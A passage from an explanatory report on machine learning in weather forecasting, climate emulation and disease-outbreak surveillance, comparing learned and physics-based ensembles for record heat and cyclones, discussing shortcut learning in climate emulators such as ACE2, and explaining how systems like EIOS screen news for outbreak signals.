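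*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) have since disputed this. Their main objection is that all three learned models were deterministic. In the example above, 33 °C is the best possible forecast of the mean, but it is 8 °C too low whenever the record is broken. If the hot outcome were 43 °C instead of 41 °C, the mean would rise only to 33.4 °C and the shortfall would grow to 9.6 °C. An ideal forecast of the mean would show the same pattern that Zhang and colleagues found, so the pattern can't prove that the models failed to extrapolate.

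The physics-based forecast in the comparison was a single possible course of the weather, not an average. In the example, it would show 41 °C a fifth of the time, so it would predict records as often as they happen. Most of those predictions would be false alarms, but a test that includes only days when a record was broken does not count them.

This objection is convincing about what the comparison can prove, but a deterministic forecast is still unsafe to use for warnings. In this example, a city that opens cooling centres when the forecast reaches 38 °C would never open them, whatever the reason for the low forecast. The city needs the 20% probability, which only an ensemble can give.

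### How the ensembles compare on records

Wessel and colleagues tested how well ensembles forecast heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast). They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a simple statistical correction, because weather services rarely issue raw model output.

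The correction adjusts the ensemble's average and spread at each location using its past errors. Suppose a raw ensemble has an average of 30 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the local record is 33 °C. Assuming a bell curve, the chance of breaking the record is about 0.1%. If past forecasts were 1 °C too cool and their spread was a third too narrow, the corrected forecast has an average of 31 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, which raises the chance to about 9%.

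| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast, 3 days ahead | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | (baseline) |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The most striking figures, in the first column, cover only days when a record fell, so an ensemble that exaggerated heat every day would do well on them. The corrected physics-based ensemble partly fits that description, because it missed as few records as WeatherNext 2 but forecast too many. The Brier score also penalises false alarms, and on that measure the correction closed only part of the gap.

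For example, four and a half days ahead, all the ensembles gave similar temperature forecasts for London on 19 July 2022. As the day approached, the physics-based ensemble converged on temperatures that were too low, and 12 hours ahead all its forecasts were below the actual temperature. The learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual value.

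Van Velthoven and colleagues used the same year but added cold and wind, and tested four learned ensembles up to ten days ahead. They included all days but scored only the part of each forecast beyond the local record, so both missed records and false alarms counted. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than ECMWF's for heat and 34 to 41% better for cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2 to 10% for heat and 9 to 17% for cold.

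Results for wind were less consistent. Three of the learned ensembles scored 16 to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble at two days, while a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse. For wind far beyond the record at ten days, two of those three, including WeatherNext 2, scored about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 also forecast such winds about five times as often as they occurred.

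For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage grew as the threshold rose further above the old record. Much of that advantage came from fewer false alarms, which is weaker evidence of extrapolation than better forecasts of extreme heat would be. At the highest threshold, ECMWF's ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it happened. Only 28 cases exceeded that threshold. Each was a single grid cell at a single time, and several may belong to the same heatwave. On those cases WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than ECMWF's, although its score over all days was 61% better.

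### Which data count as the truth

The two papers seem to disagree about ECMWF's ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many extreme ones. The two studies used different thresholds and grids, and checked the forecasts against different data.

No perfect map of past temperatures exists to check forecasts against. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, and Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, which comes from a newer version of IFS. For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The datasets differ especially over mountains, where the operational analysis's finer grid captures temperature differences between peaks and valleys that ERA5 smooths out.

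Learned models tend to score best when they are evaluated against the dataset they were trained on. Against ERA5, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 were better than ECMWF's at forecasting temperature overall. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the operational analysis, those three were 43 to 61% worse than ECMWF's at two days, while WeatherNext 2, which had trained partly on the operational analysis, was 31% better. They also repeated the deterministic comparison for 2020 and found that, on temperature records, the learned models had smaller errors than the physics-based forecast against ERA5 but larger ones against the operational analysis. On wind records, the physics-based forecast had smaller errors against both datasets, so Zhang and colleagues' finding holds up better for wind than for heat.

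Weather station readings offer a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. But 50 to 52% of station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The learned ensembles' advantage was much smaller than in the table. A forecast for a whole grid cell can't match every thermometer in it, so a city planning for heat should correct and test the forecasts against its own stations.

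Nearly all the evidence on ensembles comes from 2022, and ECMWF has since given its physics-based ensemble a finer grid. The evidence is enough to show that learned models can forecast record heat in at least some cases. Weather services don't yet have comparable evidence for relying on them to forecast record winds.

### Cyclones

The track of a tropical cyclone (a hurricane or typhoon) depends mostly on winds across thousands of kilometres, which coarse models capture well, but its strength depends on processes near the core that a 30 km grid barely resolves. AIFS fits this pattern, as it forecasts tracks much better than IFS does but tends to forecast storms that are too weak.

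Training, as well as the coarse grid, affects how well a model forecasts the strength of tropical cyclones. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, a model trained with rollout, as the operational AIFS is, forecast tracks well but greatly underestimated strength. A version given the same kind of final training without rollout kept most of the improvement in tracks. It roughly matched IFS on strength and beat it more than 36 hours ahead. A likely reason is that uncertainty about a storm's position grows over several steps, so training on those steps rewards smoothing. A developer who chose between the two versions by average error across the globe could easily pick the one that underestimates the strength of hurricanes.

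Google described WeatherNext Cyclones, a probabilistic model, in *Nature* in August 2026. The model was trained on global weather data and nearly 5,000 historical storms, and it directly forecasts each storm's position, strength and wind extent. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), its three-day forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024 were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center used the model in 2025 when predicting that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly before reaching Jamaica.

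The model now produces 1,000 forecasts for each storm, up from 50, which makes it more likely to capture unlikely disasters. If a storm has a 1% chance of strengthening suddenly, there is about a 60% chance that none of 50 forecasts will show this happening, even if the model has the odds right. With 1,000 forecasts, several would almost certainly show it.

Independent results support the claim about tracks. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a study from French research institutes and the insurer AXA, tested FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones. FGN gave better location probabilities than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 90% of the 2025 storms evaluated. The study still found weaknesses in FGN's forecasts of storm strength and in the spread of its ensemble.

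The problem with spread may be worse in WeatherNext 3, the successor to WeatherNext 2. Google announced on 3 September that the new model already supplies Search, Maps and other products (*Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports slightly smaller errors than WeatherNext 2 in cyclone track and strength. However, its ensemble forecasts of strength and wind extent are generally too narrow by a larger margin, perhaps because the larger network overfitted the cyclone data. An emergency planner who looks at the chance of the worst winds could therefore be worse off with the newer model, despite its lower average error.

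Other researchers add a correction after the weather model has run. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for learned models in general. *TC-Next* (Wang and Chen, 2026) combines a learned model's coarse forecast with satellite images. Its errors in storm strength were between a third and a sixth of those from a rule-based program that looks for storms in the same forecast. The method covers only the next 6 to 24 hours, which is late for an evacuation, but the result suggests that coarse forecasts contain more information about a storm's strength than their wind speeds alone show.

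It remains uncertain how a learned model would forecast a cyclone stronger than any in its training data. The results on heat are limited evidence because the strongest cyclone ever observed would have no equivalent anywhere in those data. A new local record, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, may resemble conditions elsewhere in a global model's training data. For example, a 40 °C day broke records in London, but the training data contain many such days in southern Spain.

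Wessel and colleagues regard the question as open and mention that it can be studied by removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the model and testing how well it forecasts them. A weather service could ask a developer to do this with the strongest storms. Somewhat encouragingly, Chalumeau and colleagues found that learned models capture physical relationships that still help prediction well beyond typical weather. However, Google DeepMind calls it an open research question why its model forecasts storm strength so well on a 28 km grid. Without an explanation, it is hard to know in advance which conditions the model can handle.

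### Physically impossible forecasts

The equations in a physics-based model rule out many absurd results, but a neural network can produce them unless developers add constraints. Early versions of AIFS forecast negative rainfall. They also forecast more convective rain (from showers and thunderstorms) than total rain, which includes convective rain.

Moldovan and colleagues fixed both errors by adding a final layer to the network. For total rain, the layer is a ReLU, which turns any negative value into zero. For convective rain, the network now outputs a fraction. The layer limits this fraction to between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by total rain. If total rain is 8 mm and the raw fraction is 1.3, the layer reduces the fraction to 1 and the forecast is 8 mm of convective rain.

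Including the layer during training also helped the network learn when it would stay dry, because any negative output now counts as "no rain". Replacing negative values with zero after the forecast would have been a simpler way to hide the first error, but it would not have helped the network learn this. The new version corrected much of the old one's excess of light rain. ECMWF added the same limits to AIFS ENS in the May 2026 upgrade.

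These limits apply to individual values. Moldovan and colleagues did not require the model to conserve mass or energy, so a forecast can gain or lose air or heat overall even when every value is plausible. A small error may do little harm over ten days, but it is a greater concern for a climate emulator that runs for decades.

Some faults also produce values that are possible but wrong, so simple limits on each value would not catch them. Lang and Magnusson report that the first version of AIFS ENS sometimes forecast unrealistic cold after the seventh day, at high elevations and in regions including the Red Sea. It also forecast traces of rain or snow over deserts, usually less than 0.1 mm in six hours. Even 0.05 mm every six hours adds up to 3 mm over 15 days, enough to mislead someone monitoring a drought.

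### What learned models still take from physics

A learned forecast can use about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one, according to Kocsis and Baran, but a weather service that retired its physics-based model to save energy would lose much of what the learned model depends on. AIFS trains on reanalyses and operational analyses, both of which come partly from IFS, and AIFS ENS uses no observations directly in training. It also starts each forecast from IFS's estimate of the current atmosphere. ECMWF still describes IFS as indispensable for high-resolution forecasts and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system.

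Because of this dependence, agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks. If a broken sensor or a manipulated observation distorts the estimate of the current atmosphere, both forecasts start from the same error. Learned models can also inherit errors from their training data. Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble had difficulty with night-time temperatures, and that the learned ensembles had the same difficulty to a lesser degree. They suggest that the learned ensembles may have picked it up from the analyses they were trained on.

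Developers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations, and WeatherNext 3 also uses some raw observations. Until such models are proven, AIFS cannot replace IFS for long at ECMWF, because it needs IFS to provide an up-to-date estimate of the atmosphere to start from. Forecasters can return to IFS if AIFS fails.

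## Projecting climate

A flood wall or power line built today has to withstand the weather of the 2070s. To size one, engineers need the odds of rare events in a climate that nobody has observed, and estimating those odds takes many long simulations. Physics-based climate models are usually too slow to run enough of them. An emulator is a machine-learning model that imitates a climate model or the observed atmosphere with less computation. Several emulators reproduce the climate of the past 45 years well, but some of them predict that land would cool if the oceans became 4 °C warmer.

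### Full emulators, hybrids and downscaling

A full emulator replaces a whole component of a climate model with a neural network. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), replaces the atmospheric component. It divides the globe into cells about 100 km wide and the air into eight layers, then predicts the atmosphere in repeated six-hour steps, as a learned weather model does. The user supplies the sea surface temperature, sea ice, sunlight and, in most versions, the concentration of carbon dioxide. Ai2 trained one version on the ERA5 reanalysis and others on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model from NOAA. Beucler and colleagues report that ACE2 runs about 130 times as fast as SHiELD at a similar resolution. They estimate from running time and the hardware's rated power that it uses about a seven-hundredth as much energy per simulated year. Neither figure includes training.

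A hybrid model uses physical equations for some processes and learns the rest. In Google's NeuralGCM, a physical core calculates the large-scale motion of the air from equations, and a neural network supplies the effects of clouds and other processes too small for the grid. Its developers train the network inside the core, with ERA5 as the target. The core also constrains rainfall, which equals the net water loss it calculates for each column of air plus the evaporation the network predicts. NeuralGCM is fast partly because its grid is coarse. At 2.8 degrees, or about 300 km at the equator, the grid has roughly an eighth as many columns as that of a one-degree model.

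Downscaling adds local detail to coarse climate model output, refining cells 50 to 200 km wide to about a kilometre. Developers train a downscaling model on fine-scale observations or high-resolution simulations, often paired with coarse versions of the same fields. Many fine patterns fit one coarse value. If a coarse cell made up of four smaller ones receives an average of 20 mm of rain, 20 mm may have fallen on each, or 80 mm on one and none on the others. A deterministic model would tend towards the average of 20 mm everywhere, so many newer models generate a range of possible patterns. Some also force each pattern to average to the coarse value.

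Downscaling can avoid most of the computation needed to run a physics-based model at high resolution. Going from a 100 km grid to a 2 km grid gives the model 2,500 times as many columns, and its time step must be about fifty times shorter to keep it stable, so it needs about 125,000 times as much computation. Downscaling instead starts from a finished coarse simulation and fills in only the variables that the planner needs.

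Learned climate models are fast mainly because they calculate less, so headline speed comparisons can mislead. Beucler and colleagues compared emulators and hybrids with physics-based models running on similar processors, and found that the learned models' speed advantage largely disappeared after adjusting for the length of each model's time step. Samudra, a learned ocean model, advances five days per step, while the model it imitates advances 15 minutes, so Samudra takes 480 times fewer steps. The extra speed doesn't help a planner who needs something the learned model leaves out. For example, Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, point out that daily output may not be enough for forecasting wind power.

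### Why a good match to the past proves little

Sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide have risen together for decades, so a model fitted to that record can divide the credit between them in many ways. Suppose a model predicts that

land warming = *aS* + *bC*

where *S* is the rise in sea surface temperature in °C and *C* is the rise in carbon dioxide, scaled so that it went up by one for every degree of sea warming in the past. The true values might be *a* = 1.4 and *b* = 0.1, but an emulator could learn *a* = −0.2 and *b* = 1.7. Both versions predict 1.5 °C of land warming whenever *S* and *C* rise by one together, so both match the past exactly. If the sea then warms by 4 °C with no change in carbon dioxide, the first predicts that land warms by 5.6 °C, and the second predicts that it cools by 0.8 °C. More years of the same record would not help, because *S* equals *C* in all of them.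 The emulator needs data in which the two differ.

Some processes are safer to learn from observations than others. CliMA, another hybrid model, learns how snow behaves from present-day data, because today's range of latitudes and altitudes plausibly covers the conditions in which snow will exist in a warmer world. Clouds are harder to learn from observations, because they respond both to temperature and directly to greenhouse gases, and the two effects are mixed together in the data. CliMA therefore calculates radiation from physical equations and learns only smaller-scale processes, such as the mixing of air between clouds and their surroundings.

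Machine learning models are usually trained to forecast accurately over a few days at most. Beucler and colleagues show that the version of ACE2 with the lowest short-range error does not necessarily have the most realistic long-term climate. They suggest running candidate versions for several simulated years during training and choosing between them by their climate statistics.

### The AIMIP comparison

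*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) put eight models from six groups through the same experiment. The groups trained their models on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014, then simulated the atmosphere from October 1978 to the end of 2024, using observed sea surface temperature and sea ice. The last ten years were the test period. Each group submitted five runs per model to show how much the results varied by chance. The models' developers wrote the paper together, but published the output for others to check.

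The rules barred carbon dioxide as an input. In earlier work, a network could infer the date from the steady rise in carbon dioxide and so learn when individual events occurred, such as major El Niños (periods when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm). Models could still learn the warming trend from sea surface temperature.

Henn and colleagues judged the models on five criteria: average errors, long-term trends, the response to El Niño, the size of day-to-day variations, and the response when the whole sea surface is 2 or 4 °C warmer. Most models had smaller average errors against ERA5 than CM4, the physics-based model included for comparison, but they had the advantage of being trained on ERA5. The models also reproduced most of the response to El Niño. Day-to-day variations in quantities other than rainfall were typically 2 to 10% too small, which is a concern for studying extremes.

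Most models underestimated the warming trend to some degree, even over the years they were trained on. Their results differed much more in the uniform-warming tests. These tests have no known right answer, but physics-based models show land warming more than the sea.

| Models | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a sea surface 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, DLESyM | Closer to ERA5 | Similar to CM4, with extra warming over land |
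| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Closer to ERA5 | General warming, but nothing extra over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Further below ERA5 | Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |

The three models that lagged furthest behind recent warming were also the three that simulated cooling over land, so a weak warming trend is a useful warning sign. Matching the recent trend is not enough, however, because the two ArchesWeather models did so and still missed the extra warming over land. DLESyM's trend result may also overstate its skill, because its training data included the first 18 months of the test period.

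NeuralGCM's result fits the argument that a physical core helps a model handle new conditions. But DLESyM did about as well and is a neural network throughout, so these tests don't show that a physical core is necessary. Henn and colleagues also considered whether some models cooled the land because they fill in the land areas of the sea temperature map with a constant value, which stays the same when the sea warms. This doesn't explain the pattern either, because the ArchesWeather models fill in those areas this way and didn't cool the land, and ACE2.1 cooled the land even though it doesn't.

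### Land that cools when the sea warms

ACE2 shows how such a failure can arise. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) examined a version that Ai2 had trained on SHiELD's simulations of 1940 to 2020, with carbon dioxide as an input. In one test they used historical sea surface temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. Near-surface air should still have warmed substantially, because its temperature follows that of the sea beneath it. In ACE2 it warmed by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020, far less than in SHiELD.

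Clark and colleagues also made the sea 4 °C warmer and left carbon dioxide at historical levels. ACE2 predicted slight warming over the ocean and cooling over land, like the version of the equation with a negative *a*. They conclude that ACE2 could not separate the effects of sea temperature and carbon dioxide, because the two were correlated throughout its training data. This is an example of shortcut learning, which also affects models that read medical images.

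Reliance on carbon dioxide cannot be the whole explanation, because ACE2.1 cooled the land in AIMIP without having carbon dioxide as an input. An earlier version trained on ERA5 with carbon dioxide had reproduced the historical trend, but removing this shortcut led ACE2.1 to underestimate it. A buyer who checked only the trend would therefore have chosen the earlier version, despite its reliance on carbon dioxide.

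### Training on combinations that never occurred

Clark and colleagues' repair was to create the missing data. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years, raising the sea surface temperature by 1 °C a year in every run. Every 30 days they set a new carbon dioxide concentration at random:

concentration = 2ⁿ × central value

where *n* is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 2. The central value was one, two or four times the 1997 concentration, depending on the run, so the whole set ranged from a quarter of that concentration to 16 times it. In these runs, an emulator that used carbon dioxide to predict the effect of a warm sea would be badly wrong.

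The new emulator trained on 90 years of simulation, about a quarter less than either of two earlier versions used. A third came from these random runs, a third from the historical simulations, and a third from climates that had settled at one, two or four times the recent concentration of carbon dioxide. When the sea was 4 °C warmer, land warmed as it should, and the pattern of warming had a typical error of only 0.22 °C relative to SHiELD. Clark and colleagues also trained an emulator on 90 years of data without the random runs. It did somewhat better than the old ACE2 but much worse than the new one, which is good evidence that the new combinations made the difference.

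A sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide gave a similar result. An older version of ACE2, connected to a simplified ocean, jumped to its final warm state within about 90 days, although the ocean had hardly begun to warm. The repaired version followed SHiELD's gradual warming. Forcing the emulator to conserve energy slowed the jump but did not prevent it, so an emulator can satisfy a physical constraint and still respond incorrectly. The constraint made little difference once training included the random runs.

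The repair makes ACE2 match SHiELD, including SHiELD's errors. The emulator still has no separate inputs for methane or aerosols (fine particles, many of which cool the climate). In the simulations with an interactive ocean, sea ice follows a fixed yearly cycle and the ocean has no changing currents. The method also cannot be used for emulators trained only on observations, because nobody can set carbon dioxide in the real atmosphere to random levels.

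A different remedy does work with observations. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, randomly hid up to 20 of ACE2's 44 input channels during training, which discourages the network from depending on any one of them. This reduced the shortfall in the 2015–2024 warming trend from 0.28 to 0.18 °C per decade, but predictions of the atmosphere's total moisture drifted further from ERA5 in the same period.

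### Stability over centuries

Many learned weather models drift from a realistic climate or break down after several months. ACE2 lasts much longer, and earlier versions ran stably for 1,000 simulated years in unchanging climates. Clark and colleagues ran the repaired version for 1,000 years at each of four carbon dioxide levels, and three of the runs were stable. In year 506 of the fourth, winds in the stratosphere fluctuated, and the water there fell to almost zero within a year. The global temperature near the ground then rose 1.6 °C over about eight years. The cause is unknown, but further tests suggest that neither the random runs nor the energy constraint was mainly responsible.

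Even one such false jump in about 3,500 simulated years is a problem for a planner who wants thousands of runs. At that rate, which is only a rough guess from a single event, 1,000 runs of 80 years would contain about 23 false jumps. These could badly distort estimates of the rarest heat or rainfall, because those estimates depend on the few most extreme runs.

Connecting a learned atmosphere model to a learned ocean model introduces other errors. SamudrACE, which joins ACE2 to Samudra, simulates about 1,500 years a day on one processor and reproduces the average climate of the physics-based model it imitates. Its El Niños are about the right size but follow a three-year cycle too closely. Its developers trained it on 200 years of simulated pre-industrial climate and are still working on emulating a changing climate.

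### Pattern scaling as a rival

Pattern scaling is a much simpler way to project local climate. It assumes that each place changes in proportion to the global average:

local change = *β* × global warming

The analyst estimates *β* for each place from existing simulations. If a place warms by 1.5 °C for every degree of global warming, the method predicts 4.5 °C of local warming in a world 3 °C warmer.

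Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues compared a linear method of this kind with ClimaX, a deep-learning model with about 100 million parameters, in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2025). On a standard benchmark, the linear method was more accurate for three of four variables, including temperature and rainfall. The rainfall result was surprising because rainfall responds to warming less regularly than temperature does.

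Part of the reason was chance variation in the benchmark, whose target values were averages of only three simulations per emissions scenario. A flexible network can learn the random wet and dry spells left in those averages as if emissions had caused them. Averaging *n* independent runs divides the typical size of this noise by √*n*, so three runs leave 58% of it and 50 runs leave 14%. With 50 runs per scenario, deep learning could beat the linear method on rainfall, but the linear method remained better on temperature.

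A planner may therefore not need a neural network to estimate average regional warming. But pattern scaling doesn't produce day-by-day weather, so it can't show how often a whole region would have a cold, windless evening. An emulator could be worth the effort for that.

### Accepting an emulator for a planning decision

Beucler and colleagues set two minimum requirements for machine learning in climate modelling. The model must include influences such as greenhouse gases explicitly enough for users to vary each one independently, and developers must test it outside its training conditions, including on extremes and hypothetical climates. In their checklist for developers, Schmidt and colleagues say an emulator should also have a defined purpose, a demonstrated advantage over a physically meaningful reference, stated uncertainties and an openly available workflow. A planner can combine the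 requirements and the checklist into a procedure to follow before using any results.

1. Write down the quantity on which the design depends. For a flood wall, this might be the daily rainfall over the river's catchment that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year of the 2070s. For a grid, it might be how often high demand coincides with low wind across the region. Reject an emulator that lacks the necessary variables or time resolution.
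2. List what changes in the chosen emissions scenario, and check that each important influence is a separate input. The repaired ACE2 passes for carbon dioxide but not for a scenario that also cuts aerosols.
3. Ask for the results of the uniform-warming, fixed-carbon-dioxide and sudden-quadrupling tests, compared with a physics-based model. Set the largest acceptable error beforehand. If land cools when the sea warms, do not use the emulator for a warmer climate.
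4. Test the whole chain, including any downscaling, on a warmer climate and on extremes that the developers kept out of training. A high-resolution simulation can stand in for the missing observations. Beucler and colleagues report that downscaling models trained only on past conditions can underestimate future change.
5. Compare the emulator with pattern scaling, where it applies, and with the planner's existing method, using the quantity from the first step. Finer maps are not an improvement in themselves. If the method corrects its output using observations, repeat the comparison with a second set, since Schmidt and colleagues cite evidence that this choice can matter more than the correction method.
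6. Run the emulator for at least as many simulated years as the design study will use, and look for sudden shifts. Include variables that the study does not need, because the jump in year 506 began in the stratosphere.

Passing all six steps does not resolve the disagreement between physics-based models. Suppose one model projects that peak river flow will rise by 10% and another projects 30%. A thousand runs of an emulator trained on the first model may give a precise estimate near 10%, but they provide no information about the second model's projection. The planner should use emulators of several models or add an allowance for the difference between them.

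Construction projects take years, so engineers have time to check an emulator's results. They can treat the results as a recommendation and simulate a sample of the cases that determine the design with a physics-based model. This caution is reasonable while practical experience is scarce. Schmidt and colleagues found that, of 60 papers that had cited ACE2 by June 2026, only two used it to produce new knowledge in a practical application.

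One of those two used very large sets of runs to estimate rare extremes of rainfall and temperature. An emulator that fails the warming tests may still suit that work if its operating range is limited to climates close to today's. A planner could then use it to estimate present flood risk, but would need another method for the 2070s.

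## Detecting and forecasting outbreaks

Health agencies use models to detect new outbreaks, estimate how many people are ill now and forecast the next few weeks. Forecasting has the best evidence of the three, because research teams have for years submitted forecasts to public collections before anyone knew the outcome. An agency can check an outbreak forecast within weeks, far sooner than anyone can check a climate projection. Checking is still difficult, because case counts arrive late and incomplete and people who hear a forecast may change their behaviour.

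### Searching case counts and news

For a familiar disease, an agency can look for outbreaks in its own case counts. *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems* describes the usual method, in which software estimates the expected number of cases from past data, sets a threshold above that number and raises a signal when the count exceeds it. An epidemiologist then investigates. If a district averages 20 salmonella cases a week with a standard deviation of 4, a threshold two standard deviations above the average would be 28. A new disease has no baseline, so this method can detect it only indirectly, for instance as an excess of pneumonia.

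Event-based surveillance fills this gap by searching news, social media and official websites for reports of unusual illness. ProMED, started in 1994, relies on a network of experts to write and verify reports, while HealthMap, launched by Boston Children's Hospital in 2006, automates part of the work (*Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases*). The World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed a larger system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). More than 125 countries now use it, according to Down To Earth's *WHO pandemic hub aims to detect new outbreaks within 24 hours*, and WHO wants every country to be able to detect a new threat within a day by 2030.

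EIOS gathers articles in many languages from over 13,000 sources, almost as soon as they are published (Togami, Griffith and colleagues, 2022, *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic*). It uses machine learning and language processing to collect and analyse them (*Building the future of public health intelligence*). Each team of analysts sets filters for topic, place, source and language, reads the articles that match, looks for official confirmation and judges the risk. BlueDot, a Canadian company, sells a similar service that also uses air travel data to estimate where a disease may spread next.

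### What the systems found in December 2019

The dates of the first COVID-19 reports support a more modest claim than the one people often cite them to prove, that such systems beat official reporting. *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* (Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) dates the first officially identified cases to around 8 December 2019. *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19* records that on 29 December a hospital in Wuhan told the health authorities about patients with unexplained pneumonia who all worked at one seafood market. On 31 December WHO's Western Pacific office found a media statement about the cases through routine screening, and EIOS picked up a ProMED report of them the same day.

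BlueDot also warned its clients on 31 December. HealthMap's automatic alert went out slightly earlier, late on 30 December in Boston, but the software rated the alert's seriousness at only 3 out of 5, as the Associated Press reported in 2020. A ProMED editor was already preparing a fuller report after a tip from a contact, and published it about half an hour later.

These systems therefore spread the news quickly once people in Wuhan had begun to write about the disease, but hospital staff had noticed it first. Researchers have since looked for earlier traces in news reports and in searches for "pneumonia" and "SARS" on Baidu, China's largest search engine. They already knew which disease, country and month to look for. To show that an alarm would have gone off in time, they would also have to run the same analysis on ordinary winters and count the false alarms.

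### Why most alerts are false

Real outbreaks are rare among the signals that a system screens, so even an accurate filter produces mostly false alerts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 signals come from real outbreaks. The filter flags 90% of the real ones (its sensitivity) and correctly dismisses 95% of the others (its specificity):

true alerts = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alerts = 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

Fewer than 2% of the alerts are real. At 20 minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 170 hours to check them all. Perfect sensitivity would find only one more outbreak, whereas raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alerts to about 100. Specificity would have to reach 99.9% for half the alerts to be real.

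Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, measured a similar trade-off at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute. For two weeks in July 2023, the officer on duty screened EIOS articles from the institute's usual 56 sources while an evaluator screened a much wider selection.

| | 56 usual sources | Over 1,000 sources |
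|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals found, out of 20 reported | 15 | 16 |
| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The wider selection meant reading 31 times as many articles to find one more signal, and it found signals a median of half a day sooner. The remaining four signals came from restricted official channels, so news scanning could not have found them. The true sensitivity may be lower than the table shows, because the 20 signals are those the institute's own team reported, so an outbreak that everyone overlooked would not count as a miss.

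The evaluation also found a fault unrelated to filtering. When the researchers checked the 56 usual sources in December, only 35 were still active. EIOS had marked five of the others as inactive, but the remaining 16 had supplied no articles since at least July and were not marked. An analyst could easily mistake a broken feed for a quiet week, so an agency should set an alarm for when a source stops supplying articles.

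### Language models as readers

A language model could reduce the reading by extracting the disease, place, date and number of cases from each report. The Joint Research Centre has tried this on WHO's outbreak notices. In *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025), researchers gave the same extraction task to several language models to reduce the risk that a figure invented by one model would end up in the database. The centre's July 2026 report, *The Digital Health Perspectives*, concludes that combining models makes extraction more reliable, and presents prototypes that also write summaries of outbreaks. It warns that language models invent facts and are slow to absorb new knowledge, a serious weakness when the disease is new. The centre's August 2026 announcement, *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, describes the research as exploratory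 and claims that AI can bring together scattered outbreak information faster than people can.

Evidence suggests that a language model's accuracy in extracting outbreak data depends heavily on the disease. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), a model listed the outbreaks described in research papers. It found all the Lassa fever outbreaks, and 83% of its entries for that disease were correct, but it found only 45% of the Zika outbreaks, and 49% of its Zika entries were correct. An agency that had tested the model only on Lassa fever would not have discovered its weaker performance on Zika.

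Buyers should also check what a vendor's percentage measures. *EpiGIS pro* reports that a language model filled in the disease field in 100% of records, but this measures completeness rather than accuracy, since a field counts as filled in even if the model invented the disease.

The gain in speed is uncertain too. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* describes a randomised trial in Japan in which five reviewers extracted data from papers on mpox. They took about half an hour per paper without a language model and 7.9 minutes less on average with one. With only 20 evaluations, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster.

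For now, it makes sense to have software find possible outbreak signals and people confirm them. BEACON, a service at Boston University, works this way. Its analysts, in 13 countries and covering 21 languages, verify each signal before publishing it, according to Boston 25 News' *‘Translates into lives saved’* (2026). Nine European countries will start using Epi+, a new multilingual platform, in 2027 (ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026)). They could repeat the Robert Koch Institute's comparison during the pilot, before staff decide which sources to read.

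### Estimating current cases from late reports

Once an agency knows about an outbreak, it needs to know how many people are ill now. Correcting recent counts for late reports is called nowcasting, and it uses past delays:

estimated cases = cases reported so far ÷ share normally reported by this point

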